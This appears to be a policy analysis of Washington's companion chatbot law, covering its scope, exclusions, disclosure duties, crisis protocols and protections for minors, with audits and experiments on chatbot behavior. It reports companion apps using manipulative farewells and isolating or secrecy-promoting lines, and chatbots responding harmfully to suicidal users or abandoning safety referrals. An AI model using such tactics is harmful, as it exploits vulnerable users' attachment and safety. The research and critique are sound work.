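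The rewrite removed the phrase that both critics had attacked, and the result was much closer to what Pincus wanted. A chatbot that can sustain a relationship now qualifies even if it never asks a personal question or discusses the user's private life. The test also now depends on what a chatbot can do rather than what it does, so a company can no longer avoid the law by pointing out that most of its users only want help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

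### The business and voice-device exclusions

The Act has four exclusions for products that would otherwise meet the definition. Two of them have nearly the same condition, but one uses "and" where the other uses "or".

The law excludes a bot that people use only for a business's operations, productivity and analysis, internal research, technical assistance or customer service, if the bot does not "sustain a relationship" over several sessions "and generate outputs" likely to stir the user's emotions. It also excludes a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice-activated assistant and does not sustain a relationship "or generate" such outputs.

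In ordinary English, people who do not drink and drive may do either one, just not both together. People who do not drink or drive do neither. If a court reads the exclusions in the same way, they work out as follows:

| What the product does | Business bot ("and") | Voice device ("or") |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sustains a relationship nor elicits emotion | Exempt | Exempt |
| Sustains a relationship but does not elicit emotion | Exempt | Not exempt |
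| Elicits emotion but does not sustain a relationship | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Does both | Not exempt | Not exempt |

Pinto and Nalaschi read the business exclusion this way, so that a bot loses it only if it does both things. A court could instead apply "does not" to both verbs. A business bot would then have to avoid both things to stay excluded, and the two columns would match.

The drafting history slightly favors reading the difference as real. California's law has "or" in its voice-device exclusion and no condition on business bots, so Washington's drafters copied the "or" and wrote the business condition themselves. In January that condition also used "or", barring business bots from creating "sustained relationship-building or emotional simulation". The February rewrite changed it to "and", which looks like a concession to businesses but could also be a hasty drafting error.

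Both exclusions refer to emotion, but Pinto and Nalaschi point out that the Act does not specify what counts as an emotional response or who would measure it. A customer is likely to be angry when a support bot refuses a refund and pleased when it reports that a lost parcel has turned up. If those reactions count, nearly every support bot is likely to elicit emotional responses, and its exemption depends entirely on whether it sustains a relationship.

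This half of the exclusion differs slightly from the definition, although Pinto and Nalaschi think it only restates it. The definition applies to a chatbot that is *able to* sustain a relationship, while the exclusion depends on whether it actually does. A retailer whose bot could remember customers may still be exempt if it has turned that feature off.

A retailer's bot that processes returns and keeps no memory between conversations is clearly exempt. One that recalls past orders is probably exempt too, since a purchase history is hardly a relationship, but MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) described bots that retain user information and personalize their responses as an unsettled case. The law is more likely to cover the bot if the retailer gives it a personality and encourages customers to chat. Zweifel-Keegan warned that a company trying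 to build brand loyalty through a chatbot "may easily stray" into regulated territory. Such a bot might also fail the exemption's "only" requirement, since it would be doing more than customer service if, for example, it talked a customer through a divorce.

Senator Boehnke proposed an amendment at the line where the condition on business bots begins. According to FastDemocracy, the Senate rejected the amendment on March 6, so the condition stayed as the House passed it.

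A smart speaker that only sets timers and reads out the weather is also an easy case. It hardly meets the definition, and the exemption would cover it if it did. A speaker that runs a language model, stores information about the household and consoles someone after a bad day would lose the exemption on either reading. The dispute is over products in between. A strict reading of "or" would deny the exemption to a speaker that tells a child a sad story, even if it keeps no memory of the child. Its maker would have to argue that the speaker was never able to sustain a relationship.

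Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists "general virtual assistants" among the excluded products, but that description is too broad. The exclusion is for a stand-alone device, so a company that offers the same assistant in a phone app cannot use it.

### Games and teaching tools

The December draft excluded "in-game bots limited to gameplay functions". The Act is stricter, excluding an in-game bot only if it keeps its replies to the game and "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on unrelated topics.

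A video game shopkeeper with prewritten lines probably isn't AI under the Act, so the law wouldn't cover it. It is disputed whether the video game exclusion applies to a character that runs on a language model and remembers the player. Players enjoy steering such characters off the subject, and no filter stops every attempt. Few of these characters will qualify if "cannot" in the exclusion means that a forbidden conversation must be impossible, but many will if it means that the developer has blocked those topics with reasonable success. The exclusion also works poorly for a game about depression, because a character could stay entirely within the story and still lose the exclusion by talking about mental health.

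Legislators narrowed the exemption for teaching tools. The Washington State Legislature's engrossed text of HB 2225, which the House passed in February, excluded "educational entities" and those "used specifically for educational purposes" from its definition of "operator". It had no exclusion for educational chatbots themselves. A school could have given pupils any chatbot without falling under the bill.

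Three days later Danica Noble of the Washington State PTA, a parents' and teachers' group, made a narrower request to the House committee. Noble hoped legislators would pass the Senate version while "preserving room for narrow educational tools", according to Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill to regulate AI companion* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing. On March 6 the Senate adopted an amendment by Wellman to the House version. The amendment removed the exemption for schools and added the present exclusion for narrowly tailored tools in "school or instructional settings". These tools must serve only specific curriculum objectives and must not provide open-ended companionship.

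A mathematics tutor that a school uses for its algebra course, and that discusses nothing else, is exempt. It is less clear whether the same tutor is exempt when sold to families, because the Act does not explain whether a home counts as an instructional setting. If the tutor remembers a pupil's progress, offers encouragement and chats about the weekend, it starts to resemble a companion. Gluck, of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, named tutors among the multipurpose tools that this kind of definition may capture.

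A general assistant on a school laptop, like the one in the North Carolina suit against Google, would not count as narrowly tailored. A Washington school that gives pupils such an assistant is no longer exempt just because it is a school, and it might itself be an operator.

### Who is an operator?

An operator is any person or entity that "makes available or controls access to" a companion chatbot for users in Washington. The Act sets no minimum size for operators, so small developers are covered, and a company based elsewhere is an operator if people in Washington use its chatbot. Read literally, "makes available" might include app stores, though nothing in the findings suggests that legislators had them in mind.

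The definition of "user" narrows the law's coverage somewhat, because it includes only people who interact with the chatbot "for personal use". Pinto and Nalaschi conclude that the Act does not apply to tools that a company gives its employees or sells to other businesses. That is right for ordinary work, but an employee who confides in a workplace chatbot may be a harder case, because the definition depends on how the person uses the chatbot, not on who pays for it.

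The December draft also counted anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot as an operator. CCIA objected that this definition could cover a wide range of businesses. Wellman's February 12 amendment deleted the word, and so did the House. A studio that builds a chatbot for a client is therefore probably not an operator, unless it also runs the service.

Another change, however, seems to broaden the law's coverage. Section 6 of the December draft exempted underlying general-purpose AI models unless they served as companions. This exemption survived both committees and was still in the Senate version after the February 12 vote. It was missing from the House version five days later and was not restored before that bill became law.

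On February 17, the House adopted Representative Callan's striking amendment and Representative Barnard's amendment to it. Either could have removed the exemption, but Barnard's is more likely to have done so because of its position in the text. FastDemocracy lists it at page 4, line 38, and another Barnard amendment, which failed, at page 5, line 3. The exemption was four lines long and came directly before the enforcement section, which Barnard had already tried to change in committee. The failed amendment was probably another attempt to change that section.

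Beau Perschbacher of the governor's office defended deleting the exemption as a way to reduce ambiguity at the February 20 hearing, according to Citizen Portal. The exemption was ambiguous because it did not apply to a model that behaved as a companion. To know whether its model was exempt, a company would first have had to decide whether the model was a companion, which was the question it needed answered. The exemption would have done little for ChatGPT anyway, since OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to the public.

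The deletion of "develops" matters more to a company that supplies a model for another company's app. Suppose a startup rents a large AI lab's model to run a companion called Luna. The startup is the operator because it makes Luna available. The lab has a good argument that it is not an operator, because it supplies a component to a business and never deals with the public. The deletion supports that argument.

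A plaintiff could reply that the laboratory "controls access", since it can cut off the startup and Luna would stop working, and that legislators considered an exemption for models and removed it. Perschbacher's explanation weakens the second argument, because it suggests that they removed the exemption to clean up the text, not to make model suppliers liable. But one official's testimony is limited evidence of what the legislature meant, and according to the same summary, the committee discussed whether the scope was clear enough without section 6. The laboratory would probably win, though its case would be stronger if the Act expressly exempted suppliers that do not deal with users.

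### How much vagueness remains

Legislators fixed the two phrases that CCIA singled out when it objected to the bill's scope, but the association's members may not have gained much. The December version exempted any bot that companies used solely for customer service. That exemption now has conditions about relationships and emotions. The changes are worse for the wellness app in CCIA's letter. An app that coaches a user toward a goal, remembers last week's setback and offers encouragement fits the new definition more easily than the old one, and no exclusion clearly applies to it.

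After the rewrite, the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation also criticized vague definitions in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), a comment it sent to both chambers on February 26. But the phrases it quoted, "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise", come from the rules about minors and don't affect which chatbots the law covers. Legislators kept both phrases.

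Lawyers who read the final text disagree about how broadly it applies. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* describes the law as aimed at chatbots that simulate emotional relationships. *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, argues that the law's exclusions show the legislature wanted a narrow definition. The exclusions are better evidence of a broad one, since smart speakers and algebra tutors would not need exemptions if the definition didn't cover them. The exclusions do show that legislators didn't want to regulate ordinary tools, which may persuade a judge in a close case, but they protect only the tools that fit their terms.

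Pinto and Nalaschi's criticism is stronger because the Act doesn't define the central word in its definition, and the main exclusion for businesses depends on an undefined emotional response. The Act gives no agency the power to write clarifying rules, so companies that are unsure whether a product is covered will have to wait for court decisions or comply anyway.

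## What must a chatbot tell its users, and how must it respond to talk of suicide?

For users of every age, operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human and have a crisis protocol for talk of suicide or self-harm. There is little evidence that these reminders make people less attached to a chatbot. The case for crisis referrals is stronger, but the products sold as companions rarely gave them in a 2026 test.

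### The "not human" notice

The operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. Under the enacted text, published by the Washington State Legislature, the notice must appear at the beginning of the interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. (Minors get it hourly if the operator knows their age or directs the chatbot to minors.)

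If each visit is a new interaction, someone who opens an app ten times a day for 15 minutes each time will see ten opening notices but never the three-hour reminder. The drafts before February also required a notice "whenever the user engages in a new session", and both chambers deleted that phrase. Legislators probably thought it repeated the rule about opening notices, but an operator could argue from the deletion that a user who returns to yesterday's chat is continuing the same interaction. That argument would gain the operator little, because more than three hours would have passed overnight and a reminder would be due.

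It is less clear whether a permanent label at the top of the screen is enough. It literally meets the requirement to display the notice every three hours, but people stop noticing labels, and a court might not consider it conspicuous. A message in the chat is safer. A voice app presumably has to speak the notice.

The December draft required a notice only where a reasonable person would be misled. Character.ai could have argued that nobody who picks a cartoon villain from a menu of AI characters is misled, so it owed most of its users no notice. Both committees removed this condition in January, a change Pincus had welcomed. Removing it also changed the notice's purpose. A notice for people who might be fooled prevents deception, but repeating it to people who already know they are talking to an AI makes sense only if the reminder itself helps them.

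The December draft had no rule about chatbots that claim to be human. The committees added a flat ban, and the floor amendments reduced it to a duty to take "reasonable measures" to prevent such claims. The rule covers the chatbot's answer when a user asks directly whether it is human, and any other output that conflicts with the notice. A chatbot that describes its childhood in Spokane probably breaks the rule. Role-play is harder to judge because the Act has no exception for fiction, and a user who asks for a human detective may want the detective to claim to be human. An operator could train its chatbot to step out of character when the user seems to be sincerely asking, and a court would probably accept that as reasonable.

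The main changes to these duties, and to the yearly count of crisis referrals, were as follows:

| Text | "Not human" notice | Health-advice notice | Claims to be human | Yearly referral count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December draft | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | None | No rule | Public |
| House committee, January 23 | Always | Required | Flat ban | Sent to the attorney general |
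| Senate committee, January 30 | Always | Required | Flat ban | Public |
| Both floor versions, February | Always | None | Reasonable measures | Public |
| The Act | Always | None | Reasonable measures | Public |

### The health-advice notice that is not in the law

Earlier versions of both bills would have required operators to tell users who asked about their health that the AI system is not a health care provider, as GovTech correctly reported while the bills were waiting for floor votes. Lawmakers had removed this notice from both bills five weeks before KIRO 7's *Washington governor signs two AI safety bills into law* listed it as part of the new law in March.

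The notice first appeared in the committee substitutes. The House substitute required it when a person was "seeking mental or other medical advice", but also at the beginning of the interaction, before an operator could know what the person would ask. The Senate substitute had nearly the same notice without the timing requirement. Senator Wellman's striking amendment of February 12 left the notice out, and so did the text that the House passed on February 17. The confusion over timing may have been one reason it was dropped.

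A user who asks a companion chatbot about a medicine will get only the general notice. A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist could still be a problem for its operator. Licensed therapists are human, so the claim arguably conflicts with the notice.

### Do reminders make people less attached?

The day after the House passed its version, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University published an opinion paper arguing that mandatory reminders may not work and could do harm. They pointed to several studies in which people who had relationships with chatbots knew that the chatbots were not human. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think this knowledge may even strengthen the bond. People confide in a chatbot partly because it will not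 judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it.

An experiment on persuasion supports the first part of their argument. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared 494 people who saw a label identifying a chatbot as AI, 497 who saw a disclosure of its persuasive intent, and 509 who saw no label. Afterwards, 98% of the people without a label knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of those who had seen one, so hardly anyone learned anything new from the label. Almost 30% of the unlabeled group even remembered seeing a label. The disclosure of intent did reduce persuasion, which suggests that a notice is more useful when it contains information people lack. However, the experiment did not measure attachment.

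The 2% who answered "a human" or "not sure" would still be 20,000 people in a population of a million, and young children or people with delusions may be confused more often than survey participants. An opening notice could help people who are confused, and it costs the operator almost nothing.

For everyone else, a chatbot's behavior probably affects attachment more than a label does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking versions raised every measure of attachment, including how much people relied on the chatbot and how well they felt it understood them. The effect was greatest at a moderate setting. A one-sentence disclosure every three hours seems unlikely to offset hours of such conversation. The Act restricts manipulative engagement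 techniques only for minors.

The evidence that reminders do harm is weaker. Laestadius warned that telling isolated people that their one source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". Campos-Castillo suggested that a user might even consider suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality, and noted that one young person who died had expressed that wish in a final message. Both concerns are plausible, but neither researcher had measured the effect of a reminder.

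*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year. When an update made the chatbot colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved as if for a companion, despite knowing that it was not human. But this is one person's account, and the company had changed the chatbot's whole manner, which is a much bigger change than adding a notice.

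Other researchers favor explicit reminders. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who disclosed more to companion chatbots tended to have lower well-being, and recommended stating explicitly that a chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care. The correlation is a reason to worry about intimate disclosure, but it does not show that a notice would help, since unhappy people may confide more.

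The opening notice is therefore easy to defend, but the three-hour reminder for adults is closer to a guess. Both researchers want studies of how to phrase reminders, according to Michigan State University (2026), and Laestadius also wants to know when to pause them. The Act does not allow a pause, even during a conversation about suicide. But three hours is the maximum interval, so an operator can give the reminder early to avoid interrupting at a bad moment. The operator can also word it gently and add a crisis number, as long as the notice is clear.

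### What the crisis protocol must contain

An operator may offer a companion chatbot only if the operator "maintains and implements" a crisis protocol, so a written policy that nobody follows would not satisfy the rule.

The protocol must include reasonable methods for identifying "expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm ...". Self-harm means intentional self-injury, whether or not the person intends to die. Including eating disorders makes detection much harder. A girl who asks how to hide skipped meals from her parents may never mention injury or death, so a filter that looks only for suicidal phrases would miss her.

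The protocol does not cover threats against other people. The House's committee and floor versions referred in places to expressions of "harm", which could have included such threats, but the Act uses "self-harm" throughout. The statement of legislative intent also mentions "emotional crisis", but the operative section does not, so a panic attack or a bereavement does not by itself require a referral.

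When the operator detects a user at risk, it must send an automated or human-mediated response that refers the user to "appropriate crisis resources, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line". The obvious choice is the national 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which people can call, text or contact by online chat. According to Ruckle's briefing, it offers interpretation in more than 240 languages and dialects. A standard message with the number would probably meet the requirement for suicidal users, but the "appropriate" resource for a user with an eating disorder may be a different service.

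The Act does not require the operator to end the conversation, alert a parent or call emergency services. The inaction the Habib family alleges would therefore not by itself violate the Act if the operator made the referral and met its other duties.

The protocol must also include reasonable measures to prevent content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm". The December draft covered any description of self-harm, which, read literally, would have included a plot summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. The narrower wording lets a chatbot discuss suicide, which it must do to ask users whether they are safe. It is slightly unclear whether this clause covers advice on extreme dieting, since eating disorders appear only in the detection clause, but a judge would probably read the two clauses together.

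Mayer Brown notes that Washington, unlike California and Oregon, sets no specific clinical or evidence-based standard for the protocol. What counts as "reasonable" will probably depend on what detection systems can do and how a product compares with its competitors.

### How well chatbots respond now

Early audits scored single replies to suicidal messages and often found them inadequate. The strongest general-purpose models now do much better on this measure. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each conversation opened with an explicit statement, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. In 99.7% of conversations the first reply recommended outside help, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource such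 as a crisis line.

The simulated user then refused the referral and kept refusing, up to ten times, as long as the chatbot kept recommending help. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, almost always stopping after the first. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

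Some chatbots kept asking about the user's safety after they stopped referring the user to help. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply after a refusal, and in 76% of conversations it referred the user to help again after the user changed the subject to medieval history. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 2% of such replies. Few chatbots tried to find out why the user was refusing help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 asked what stood in the way. Nepal and colleagues also found that chatbots that stopped referring sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

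The Act seems to require only one referral, and it has no rule about what to do if the user declines it. Refusal is probably common, since only a minority of people call a crisis line when a search for suicide-related information brings up its number. Oregon's law, by contrast, requires operators to plan a further response for users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. Nobody yet knows what that response should be, though repeating the phone number would not help much, and dropping the subject after the first refusal could be worse.

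The audit probably overstates how reliable ordinary products are. The researchers tested the models directly, without the hidden instructions that companies add to their apps, and the opening messages were blunt. They also didn't test any dedicated companion apps.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of two companion apps, Character.ai and Replika, alongside four general chatbots. An AI model played six characters, including a teenage boy and girl, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The character had suicidal thoughts without a plan in half of the conversations and was planning suicide in the other half. A second AI model labeled each reply.

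The companion apps did far worse than the general chatbots, providing crisis referrals at a rate of 5.4%, compared with 82.9%. They fully recognized the risk in 49.4% of conversations, while the general chatbots did so in 92.7%. Character.ai also did worse as the danger increased. The three personas tested fully recognized the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about a plan.

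The Act is right to require more than detection, because a chatbot can recognize a risk and still respond unsafely. Grok 4.3 recognized the risk in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of all its conversations contained five or more harmful responses, such as validating a harmful belief or encouraging a dangerous step. That share was 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% for GPT-5.5, and between 76.7% and 92.5% for the companion apps.

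These numbers are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful and helpful behavior, but an OpenAI model applied them to the conversations, some of which were with an OpenAI chatbot. The characters were Singaporean and used some local language, which may have confused products built mainly for Americans. Still, the gap in referrals is so wide that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. If Character.ai or Replika performs similarly in Washington in January 2027, its operator will have trouble showing that its detection methods are reasonable.

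An operator can test its own product before then. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a check of VERA-MH, an open-source safety test, using 90 simulated conversations based on ten user profiles written by clinicians. Both clinicians and AI models rated the conversations. Results from such a test would give an operator some evidence that its methods were reasonable.

### Why most alerts may be false

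Even a good detector will flag mostly people who are not at risk, because so few users are. Take a hypothetical chatbot with 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk in a given week. (The rate comes from OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT.) Suppose the detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
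| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 12% of the alerts (1,350 of 11,335) are correct, even though the detector is wrong for only about 1% of users.

These false alerts are acceptable for a referral. Someone writing a murder mystery loses a few seconds reading about 988, while 1,350 people at risk see the number. It would be reasonable to make the detector more sensitive to catch some of the 150 people it misses, even if that causes more false alerts. But it can be made too sensitive, because users who see the message every day for no reason may learn to ignore it.

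If the operator responded to every alert with a stronger intervention, such as sending the police, 9,985 people would get a visit they didn't need. If employees spent five minutes reviewing each alert, the work would take about 945 hours a week, or about 24 full-time employees. Review before any drastic step is probably still worth the cost to a large company, because an employee who reads the conversation can often tell someone writing a novel from someone in danger.

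A California bill would combine the two approaches. Under the April text, as described in *AB 1988* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), the first credible sign that a user intends to harm themselves or others would trigger a warning and a referral to 988. After a second sign within 72 hours, the chatbot could not reply until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation.

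Waiting for a second alert can prevent many unjustified pauses. If the hypothetical detector's errors were independent, two alerts in a row would flag 1,215 people at risk and only about 100 others, so 92% of the pauses would be justified. The real figure would be lower because errors are rarely independent. The novelist, for example, will probably set off the detector again in the next chapter. A pause could also hurt the people it is meant to protect if it cuts off a lonely person in the middle of a crisis and leaves them to wait for a stranger.

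The share of alerts that are correct also depends on who uses the product. If 1.5% of users were at risk, ten times the rate in the example, about 58% of single alerts from the same detector would be correct. A companion app that attracts lonely or distressed people may have a share of at-risk users closer to 1.5% than a general assistant does, which would make stronger interventions easier to justify.

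### The yearly count of referrals

Operators must publish the details of their protocol, including the safeguards they use, on their websites and inside any app that offers the chatbot. They must also publish the number of crisis referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year. Under the House committee's version, operators would have reported that number only to the attorney general, but the floor version restored the requirement to publish it.

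The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the first preceding calendar year is 2026, before the law was in force. Read literally, the Act requires an operator to publish a count of referrals that it had no duty under the Act to make or record. Some companies will have the number because California has required crisis referrals since January 2026. An article on Mondaq advised operators to start building systems to collect this data. A company that kept no records could argue that the duty begins with referrals made in 2027, but until a court settles the point, publishing whatever it has and explaining the gap would be wise. The Act sets no deadline for the first report or for later updates.

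The Act also does not define a "crisis referral notification" or limit the total to users in Washington, so it is unclear what to count. One company might count each person once and another every message. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, in a typical conversation with the same user, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have produced about 11 referrals before the change of subject and Claude Opus 5.5 about one.

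A high number could therefore mean that many users were in distress, that the chatbot repeatedly referred the same people, or that the detector flagged many people who were not at risk. The hypothetical operator above would report 11,335 referrals for a single week, of which 9,985 went to people who were not at risk. A low number could mean that few users needed help or that the detector missed them. The total would not show whether anyone called the hotline or whether the call helped. Operators could voluntarily publish more useful figures, such as the number of different people who received a referral, the share who tapped the link to the crisis line, and the number of at-risk users the detector missed in a sample of conversations checked by clinicians.

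## What extra rules protect minors, and how does a company know who is a minor?

An operator has extra duties toward any user it knows to be under 18, and toward everyone who uses a chatbot directed to minors. For these users, it must repeat the "not human" notice every hour and take reasonable measures against sexual content and manipulative engagement techniques. But the Act does not require operators to check users' ages, so a 14-year-old who gives a general-purpose chatbot a false birth date may get only the protections adults get.

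### The two triggers

The December draft applied the extra rules only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor. Representative Thomas's substitute also applied them to chatbots "directed to minors". Without this change, the maker of a chatbot for ten-year-olds could have avoided the rules by never asking a child's age. The House committee approved the substitute by seven votes to three, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances AI "companion chatbot" substitute after rejecting private-rights amendment* (2026).

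The Act does not define "directed to minors". The federal rule on the online privacy of children under 13 uses a similar phrase and lists relevant evidence, such as a site's subject matter and its use of animated characters. A Washington court might consider the same evidence, but it would be less useful for identifying products aimed at teenagers, who share many tastes with young adults. An anime character who jokes about exams could be meant for a 16-year-old or a 20-year-old. On a service like Character.ai, which offers millions of characters, it is also unclear whether the test applies to each character or to the whole service.

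If a chatbot is directed to minors, it doesn't matter whether the operator knows that a user is a minor. An adult who uses the chatbot must get the hourly notice too, and most of the ban on manipulative techniques protects any "user". Only the rule on sexual content is limited to conversations "with minors".

### Hourly notices and sexual content

The December draft set the same three-hour interval between notices for minors and adults. The House committee cut the interval for minors to one hour. In a three-and-a-half-hour session, a minor now gets at least four notices and an adult at least two.

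The rule on sexual content has not changed since December. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue with minors", and the Act defines neither term. The Reason Foundation objected that "suggestive" would lead to litigation over tone, context and intent. Flirting does depend on all three, since a chatbot can flirt without using explicit words.

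Sex education may be a bigger practical problem. A 15-year-old who asks how contraception works needs a frank answer, and the Act has no express exception for such answers. A factual answer is probably not "sexually explicit" in the ordinary sense, but a cautious company could block the whole subject for minors, and nothing in the Act would discourage that.

### The eight manipulative techniques

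The Act describes manipulative engagement techniques as those that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user", and it gives eight examples. The December draft had three. The House committee added a fourth, on romance, in January, and the versions the two chambers passed in February had four more. The dialogue below is invented.

| Technique | First appeared | Probably counts | Probably doesn't |
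|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | December draft | "Come back tonight and tell me everything." | "Good luck with the test." |
| Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | December draft | "Nobody else I talk to is as special as you." | "Your second paragraph is the strongest." |
| Mimicking a romantic partner or building a romantic bond | House committee, January | "I've never felt this way about anyone." | "It sounds as if you really like him." |
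| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave | December draft | "You're going? I'll be all alone." | "Bye! Have a good evening." |
| Promoting isolation, exclusive reliance or similar dependence | February | "Your friends don't get you the way I do." | "Is there a friend you could tell?" |
| Encouraging a minor to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | February | "Let's keep this between us." | "Do you want to plan what to tell your mom?" |
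| Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often | February | "If you skip a day, we'll lose what we have." | "You've been here a while. Want to stop?" |
| Soliciting spending as necessary to maintain the relationship | February | "Get Premium so I don't have to forget you." | "Premium stores longer chats." |

The examples about praise, isolation and breaks depend on what the chatbot's words are "designed" to do. No one writes a language model's individual replies, so a plaintiff would probably need other evidence of design, such as the hidden instructions the company gave the chatbot or a decision to train it on replies that kept teenagers talking. Warm praise for a good essay is probably lawful unless the company tuned its chatbot to flatter users into staying longer.

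The phrase about an emotional relationship also protects some ordinary products. A vocabulary app that tells a child to practice every day is suggesting that the child return frequently, but a daily quiz is hardly an emotional relationship. A student rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* with a chatbot as Juliet should be safe for the same reason. (A plaintiff could reply that the phrase only describes the listed techniques and isn't something that anyone has to prove. The comma before it in the Act gives that reading some support.)

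The rule on secrecy is harder to apply. Alexis Hiniker's transcripts, in which chatbots told children that they didn't have to tell their parents, are a clear case of the sixth technique. But suppose a gay teenager with hostile parents asks whether he has to come out to them. "You don't have to tell them before you're ready" is sensible advice, yet it is similar to what the chatbots said in the transcripts. The important difference is that those chatbots offered themselves as a substitute for the parents. An operator would be safer if its chatbot suggested another trusted adult, such as a school counselor.

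Banning the first technique may conflict with good crisis support. If a suicidal teenager agrees to call a hotline, a chatbot might ask her to come back afterward and say how it went. That is a reasonable way to check on her safety, but it also prompts her to return for emotional support. I doubt a court would penalize it, since operators only have to take reasonable measures, but a nervous company might remove such messages anyway.

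### What follows from an open-ended list

The rule introduces its eight examples with the word "including," so other techniques can also break it, and an operator can't comply just by filtering for those eight. In its Mondaq article, the law firm BakerHostetler advises operators to treat chatbot behavior as riskier the closer it comes to a listed example, especially if borderline tactics recur over a long relationship.

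The list will still probably influence what a court adds to it, because courts often interpret a general term in light of the examples that follow it. A chatbot that complains of loneliness mid-conversation is outside the fourth example, because the user hasn't tried to leave, but it does much the same thing. The case for adding first-person speech is weaker. Pincus predicted that companies' lawyers would argue that legislators never meant to include it, and that argument is stronger now that legislators have left it off the list despite his request.

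### Experiments on saying goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a study led by Harvard Business School, provides the best evidence on these tactics. The team had a language model play the user in short conversations with six companion apps. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app, and two of the researchers classified the replies by hand.

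PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to a goodbye 118 times, Talkie 114, Replika 62, Character.ai 53 and Chai 27. Together that is 374 of 1,000 goodbyes, or 37%. This figure excludes the sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, which gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. The goodbyes were scripted, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

The Flourish result matters for the "reasonable measures" standard because it shows that a companion app can let people leave. Laura Marquez Garrett, an attorney for families who say technology products harmed their children, made a similar point to legislators, testifying that some AI products encourage suicide and others do not (Sundberg, 2026, *Washington Legislature Grapples with Slew of Bills Regulating AI*). A company whose competitors avoid a problem will have trouble arguing that no reasonable measure would prevent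 it.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and choose a farewell message. Each person then received one of six randomly assigned replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of the replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated, among other things, whether the company deserved to be sued.

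| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | "Deserves to be sued", out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 17 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 17 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 37 |
| Complaining that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 20 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 16 |
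| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 31 |

People stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and the hint did not make them want to sue more than a neutral goodbye did. They stayed out of curiosity, and the researchers found no sign that they enjoyed themselves more. In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

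This is a problem for the Act because its list does not clearly cover the hint, which simulates no distress, loneliness or guilt. A plaintiff could call the hint a statement designed to discourage breaks, or argue that the word "including" means the list is not exhaustive. But it is hard to say that the tactic prolongs an emotional relationship if it works on someone who first used the chatbot five minutes ago. Users are also unlikely to complain about it. The plea not to leave is clearly on the list, but it was the least effective of the five tactics at keeping people in the chat.

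The experiments are limited evidence for a law about children. The participants were all adults, with an average age in the forties, and in the main experiment the researchers decided when participants should say goodbye. Staying an extra 80 seconds is also not harmful in itself. Katie Davis's reasoning about self-control suggests that teenagers would be more susceptible, but these experiments can't confirm that.

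### Tests of minors' accounts

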